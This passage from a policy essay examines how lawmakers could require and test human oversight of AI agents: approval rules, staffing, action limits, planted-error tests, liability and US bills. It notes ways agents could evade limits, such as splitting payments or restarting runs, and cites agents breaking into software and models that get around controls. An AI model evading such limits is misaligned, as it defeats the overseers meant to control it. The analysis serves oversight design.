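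Such boundaries limit the damage an agent can do, but they can't ensure that its work is good. If the retailer's agent had counted every exchange as a return, it would not have removed any orders or set off a trigger. Its report would have been wrong, and the analyst would have found out only if she knew the business well enough to ask how it had counted exchanges.

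## How an oversight requirement could be written and checked

A legislature could make oversight a legal duty in at least five ways. It could require a person to approve an agent's actions, or require the overseer to have a stated amount of time, training and authority. It could make the oversight pass a test. It could bar certain actions, running times or payments unless someone approves them. Or it could leave supervision to the companies and make the developer pay for any harm. Here is how each rule might work for a bank whose coding agent runs on a frontier developer's model inside a start-up's product:

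| Rule | What an inspector could measure | How a firm could comply in name only | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve | Whether each action has an approval, and how long it took | Staff click "approve" within seconds | The bank, in waiting time |
| The overseer must have time, training and authority | Rosters, requests per hour, training records, and how often managers reverse her refusals | She is on the roster but spends the day on other work | The bank, in salaries |
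| Oversight must pass a test | The share of planted errors caught, and how fast | The bank plants easy errors, or warns staff beforehand | The bank, in testing fees and staff time |
| No listed action, long run or large payment without approval | The agent's log, compared with server and payment records | The bank splits one job into several that fall under the limit | The bank, in delay, and the start-up, which has to build the block |
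| The developer pays for harm | Nothing beforehand; a court examines the damage and its cause | The developer's contracts pass the cost to the bank | The developer and its insurer, then customers through prices |

### Approvals, staffing and limits

The main advantage of a rule requiring human approval is that an inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. The timestamps also give some evidence of how carefully staff review requests, since nobody reads a 300-line change in four seconds. But if the law set a minimum review time of two minutes, staff could leave the request open while they did something else.

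Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, but it does not mention time. The legislature could fill this gap with a staffing rule that caps the number of requests each overseer handles. At two minutes per review, 150 requests an hour would need five overseers, and an inspector could check the roster to confirm that five were on duty. But a trained overseer with plenty of time can still miss a fault.

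Limits are easier to enforce because software can block a payment or a deletion whatever the agent tries, but they are harder to draft. An agent could get around a limit of $10,000 per payment by making three payments of $4,000, so the limit should apply to the whole task. It could get around a limit of eight hours per run by restarting every seven. A time limit also allows more actions as agents get faster, so a limit on the number of actions would stay effective for longer. A list of forbidden actions would probably not have stopped the retailer's agent from filtering out its business customers, unless the list also capped the total number of records an agent could remove.

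### Planted-error tests

When a tester plants a harmful request in the overseer's queue, the software must prevent the request from being carried out if the overseer approves it, for instance by changing only the text she sees.

The law would have to set the number of planted errors and the pass mark. If an overseer catches each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, her chance of catching at least *m* out of *n* is

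$$\sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}$$

| Share of errors she really catches | Chance of passing at 4 of 5 | At 16 of 20 | At 14 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 80% | 74% | 63% | 91% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | Over 99% |

If a test has five planted errors and a pass mark of four, nearly one in five overseers who miss half of all errors would pass. With twenty errors and a pass mark of 16, hardly any of those overseers would pass, but more than a third of overseers who catch exactly 80% of errors would fail. A legislature that wants overseers to catch 80% should therefore set the mark nearer 14. If an overseer handles 40 requests a day and one in 50 contains a planted error, the twenty-error test takes 25 working days. Planting errors more often would shorten the test, but the overseer would then be looking for something much more common than a real fault.

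An overseer can be tested by planting errors in the agent's requests and checking whether she refuses them in time. The test must also count how many sound requests she refuses, because an overseer who refuses everything would catch every planted error. The time limit has to vary with the task, because a refusal is useless once the damage is permanent. Someone outside the firm should choose the errors and model them on the agent's real failures.

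The hardest choice is whether to test the human overseer alone or together with the software. In Anthropic's trial, an automated check blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people refused 13.6%. If the law tested only the two together, a firm with good software could pass even if its overseer paid no attention, but almost nobody would pass a test of people alone on unfiltered commands. It would make more sense to test both together on all commands, and the overseer separately on those the software lets through.

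### Liability for harm

Relying on liability would avoid the need to draft an oversight requirement, because the developer would decide how much supervision is worth paying for. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say in the report of the Singapore exchange on AI safety that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to adopt good practice. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts warn that American law may not cover rogue agents.

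Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who wanted a place in a full exercise class. His agent allegedly broke into the booking software and gave him another customer's place. The legal dispute is over whether a company should pay for any harm its agent causes (strict liability) or only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Courts may also divide responsibility among several companies.

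Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026). Courts must still decide which of them must pay damages. Srinivasan wants legislators to require records that make an agent's actions traceable, before accidents force courts to improvise.

The model's developer is the hardest to hold liable. A harmed customer usually has a contract with the deployer, not the developer. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, finds that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers". Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, also thinks the law needs to change before liability can restrain these companies. Herbosch (2025), however,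 argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI disrupts traditional liability law less than people assume. In the EU, a revised directive will bring AI systems under strict product liability from 9 December 2026.

The gap matters for oversight because it changes what a developer will pay for. Suppose better supervision costs *C* a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from *p*<sub>0</sub> to *p*<sub>1</sub>. If the accident would do damage *L* and courts would charge the developer a share *s* of it, the supervision pays for itself when

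$$s\,(p_0-p_1)\,L>C$$

If supervision costs $2 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a $500 million accident from 1% to 0.4%, it prevents $3 million of expected damage a year. A developer that would have to pay for all the damage should therefore buy the supervision, but one that expects to pay for half saves only $1.5 million and should not, if it cares only about money. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, which is what worries people most about frontier models.

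interface, a European think tank, points to Britain's Automated Vehicles Act as a model. Under the Act, liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. For agents, the same idea would protect a user who can only observe. But a supplier could add an approval button and call the user an approver, which would keep the liability on her.

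### Dividing duties between builders and deployers

Passi and Singh want builders and deployers to share the work of oversight, so that users do not become "liability sponges". They give three recommendations to each. At the bank, these might look as follows:

| Who | Recommendation | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Let users connect a result to the work behind it | The team leader clicks on a changed line and sees which commands led to it |
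| Builder | Give users practical controls and guidance for limiting the agent beforehand | One setting keeps the agent out of the payment database |
| Builder | Choose what to show according to the task and the user | The team leader gets a warning about fraud checks, not a list of every file opened |
| Deployer | Secure audit rights, independent review and clear procedures for reporting failures | The bank's contract entitles it to the start-up's logs after an incident |
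| Deployer | Assign oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it | The team leader may refuse a change without asking her director |
| Deployer | Build oversight into several levels of the organisation | The risk department looks for patterns across all teams |

The audit right may be the most valuable of these, because the start-up may hold the only full record of what the agent did. An inspector could check for this right by reading the contract. It is much harder to check whether controls are "intuitive", though a tester could ask ten users to block the agent's access to the payment database and count how many succeed.

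Passi and Singh use "builders" for everyone who makes the agent. A law would have to separate start-ups from frontier developers, because a start-up can add a setting but cannot retrain a model that tries to get around it. Bengio and colleagues also include cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that no single actor can make agents safe. That is true, but shared responsibility also lets each company blame the others, so a law should give each duty to the one company that can carry it out.

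### What the proposals before Congress cover

Most of the current American proposals concern the release of models or the pace of development. They say very little about how anyone should supervise an agent at work:

| Proposal | What it would control | Supervision of agents at work |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers' frameworks, audits and incident reports | Not among the subjects that a framework must cover |
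| Amodei's outline | Training, internal use, release and pace | No direct duty, but outside evaluators could see how a developer supervises its agents |
| Anthropic's October bill | Evaluation of models, and blocking them through the courts | No such duty in press accounts |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Whether anyone may develop the most advanced AI | A new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown |

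Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its requirements would not apply to most companies that use AI, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), so the bank would have no new duties. In July the two introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Obernolte's office, 2026) describes as part of the same framework.

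The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending for the previous three years. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a framework and a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also face assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations".

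A verifier would apply for its licence with a plan that sets out its tests, its methods and how it would correct failings. The government could revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards. In that last case, the verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and that the developer had ignored its advice. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to report faults, perhaps too many. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

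For agents, the bill would improve on California's SB 53 by counting "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would very probably have had to report its July break-in under this rule. The bill would also direct a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks, covering at least the subjects the bill lists. That wording may leave room to add the supervision of agents. Without a requirement on supervision, human oversight would matter mainly in the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, much as it does in California's law.

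According to the bill's summary on BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or deployment in an emergency. The summary also says the bill would override state laws that impose new duties on auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting, which could include the Illinois audits. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

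Amodei named five principles for legislation in November. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them:

- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use;
- tests by the government or licensed third parties, who could block both releases and internal training;
- evaluators inside the companies;
- a wait before a significantly more capable model helps to improve the next one;
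- capability thresholds that block models whose safety has not kept up.

The wait comes closest to a rule about agents, since it bars one kind of work for a fixed time. An inspector could compare the date when training ended with records of which model the research agents used. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 for everyone. Anthropic exempts safety and security research, so a developer with a similar exemption could relabel other research as safety or security work. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström imagines six more generations of Claude after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, while six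 of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months.

Anthropic's proposals are milder than its chief executive's. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company asks developers to publish regular risk reports and have an independent evaluator review them. Under its confidential bill, which became public in October, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

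*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Breaking the ban could carry up to 20 years in prison. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. To apply this definition, an inspector would need to know which humans to compare the system with, and on how many tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the forbidden traits.

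### Capture and lost speed

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics had read the company's earlier warnings as business strategy.

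The bill's audits start at $1 billion of AI spending, so they are unlikely to keep small rivals out, which is the usual fear about expensive rules. Regulatory capture could more easily happen through the verifiers. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, looks forward to a competitive market of verifiers, but if developers can choose their verifier, they may prefer a lenient one. The threat of losing a licence should help if the government is willing to carry it out.

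There may also be too few competent verifiers at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in one federal proposal rely on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. This is a reason to begin with duties that an inspector can already check, such as access limits and complete logs.

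The proposed 90-day wait would slow developers down, which is a real drawback. Amodei calls even a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A law that bound all of them would keep any one from falling behind the others, but it would not bind Chinese developers, whom Amodei puts at most six to twelve months behind. If Chinese developers did not wait, the delay could use up between a quarter and half of that lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the developer could still sell the new model and use it for safety work. A duty to supervise agents would cause even less delay if it covered only a few kinds of action.

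### A sample clause

The illustrative clause below does not come from any bill. It combines limits, staffing requirements and a test, and divides the duties among three companies.

An illustrative clause could require any organisation that uses an AI agent, including a developer that uses its own agents internally, to prevent the agent from taking a "reserved action" until a named overseer approves it. An action would be reserved if nobody could fully reverse it within a day, if it changed a live system that other people depend on, if it gave any agent new access, credentials or money, or if it put an agent's work into the training or testing of a frontier model. The overseer would need the training to judge the request, the authority to refuse it and enough time to examine it. An overseer could approve an action in advance if the approval specified the action's trigger and extent and an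 expiry time. Every three months, an independent tester would plant 20 harmful requests, and the organisation's software and overseers together would have to stop at least 18 in time to prevent harm. The tester would also give the overseers 20 harmful requests that the software had missed, of which they would have to stop at least 14. Overseers could refuse no more than one sound request in ten. If the organisation failed, its agents could not take reserved actions until it passed. The product builder would have to enforce these limits in software that the agent could not alter, and give the organisation a complete log. The model's developer would have to test whether the model tries to evade such limits, and report the results to builders.

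If the bank's coding agent tries to switch off a fraud check, paragraph 2(b) stops it until the team leader decides. The test would be difficult to pass. At the combined rate in Anthropic's trial, about 90%, the bank would reach 18 out of 20 about two times in three. But people in that trial caught only about 5% of what the software missed, so the bank's overseers would almost certainly fail their part of the test. They would need fewer requests than those testers had, and an explanation of each. The clause would also impose the same tests on a bakery whose agent orders flour, so a legislature would probably exempt small deployers or low-value actions.

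Suppose a frontier developer's research agent writes the automatic grader for a new model. Paragraph 2(d) requires someone to approve the grader before training starts, which is the right moment. But agents now write most of the code at some developers, and nearly all of that code contributes to a model, so the paragraph as drafted could require thousands of approvals a week. It would work better to require one approval of the data, grader and tests before any training run above a stated size. Planting errors to test the reviewers doesn't suit this case, since a developer may have only a few such runs a year. Testers could instead give reviewers old graders with known faults. The clause would not cover a bad analysis that misleads researchers but never enters training.

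The three hospitals could keep their arrangement for the crisis agent. Paragraph 4 allows the agent to isolate up to 20 office computers at once, and the deputy and the senior doctor would still decide whether to disconnect the blood-test server. But the testing schedule is too heavy. Forty planted requests a quarter is about three a week, which would exhaust the on-call engineers if the requests came at night. The penalty is a bigger problem, because a hospital that failed would lose its automatic defence against the next attack. Lowering the number of computers the agent may isolate would be a safer penalty.

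If nobody had foreseen an attack, no response to it would have been approved in advance, so the agent would have to wait for a person while the damage spread. A general exception for emergencies would let any firm call a missed deadline an emergency. A narrower exception could allow only blocking or isolating measures that a person can lift within the hour, and require the agent to call the overseer as soon as it acts.
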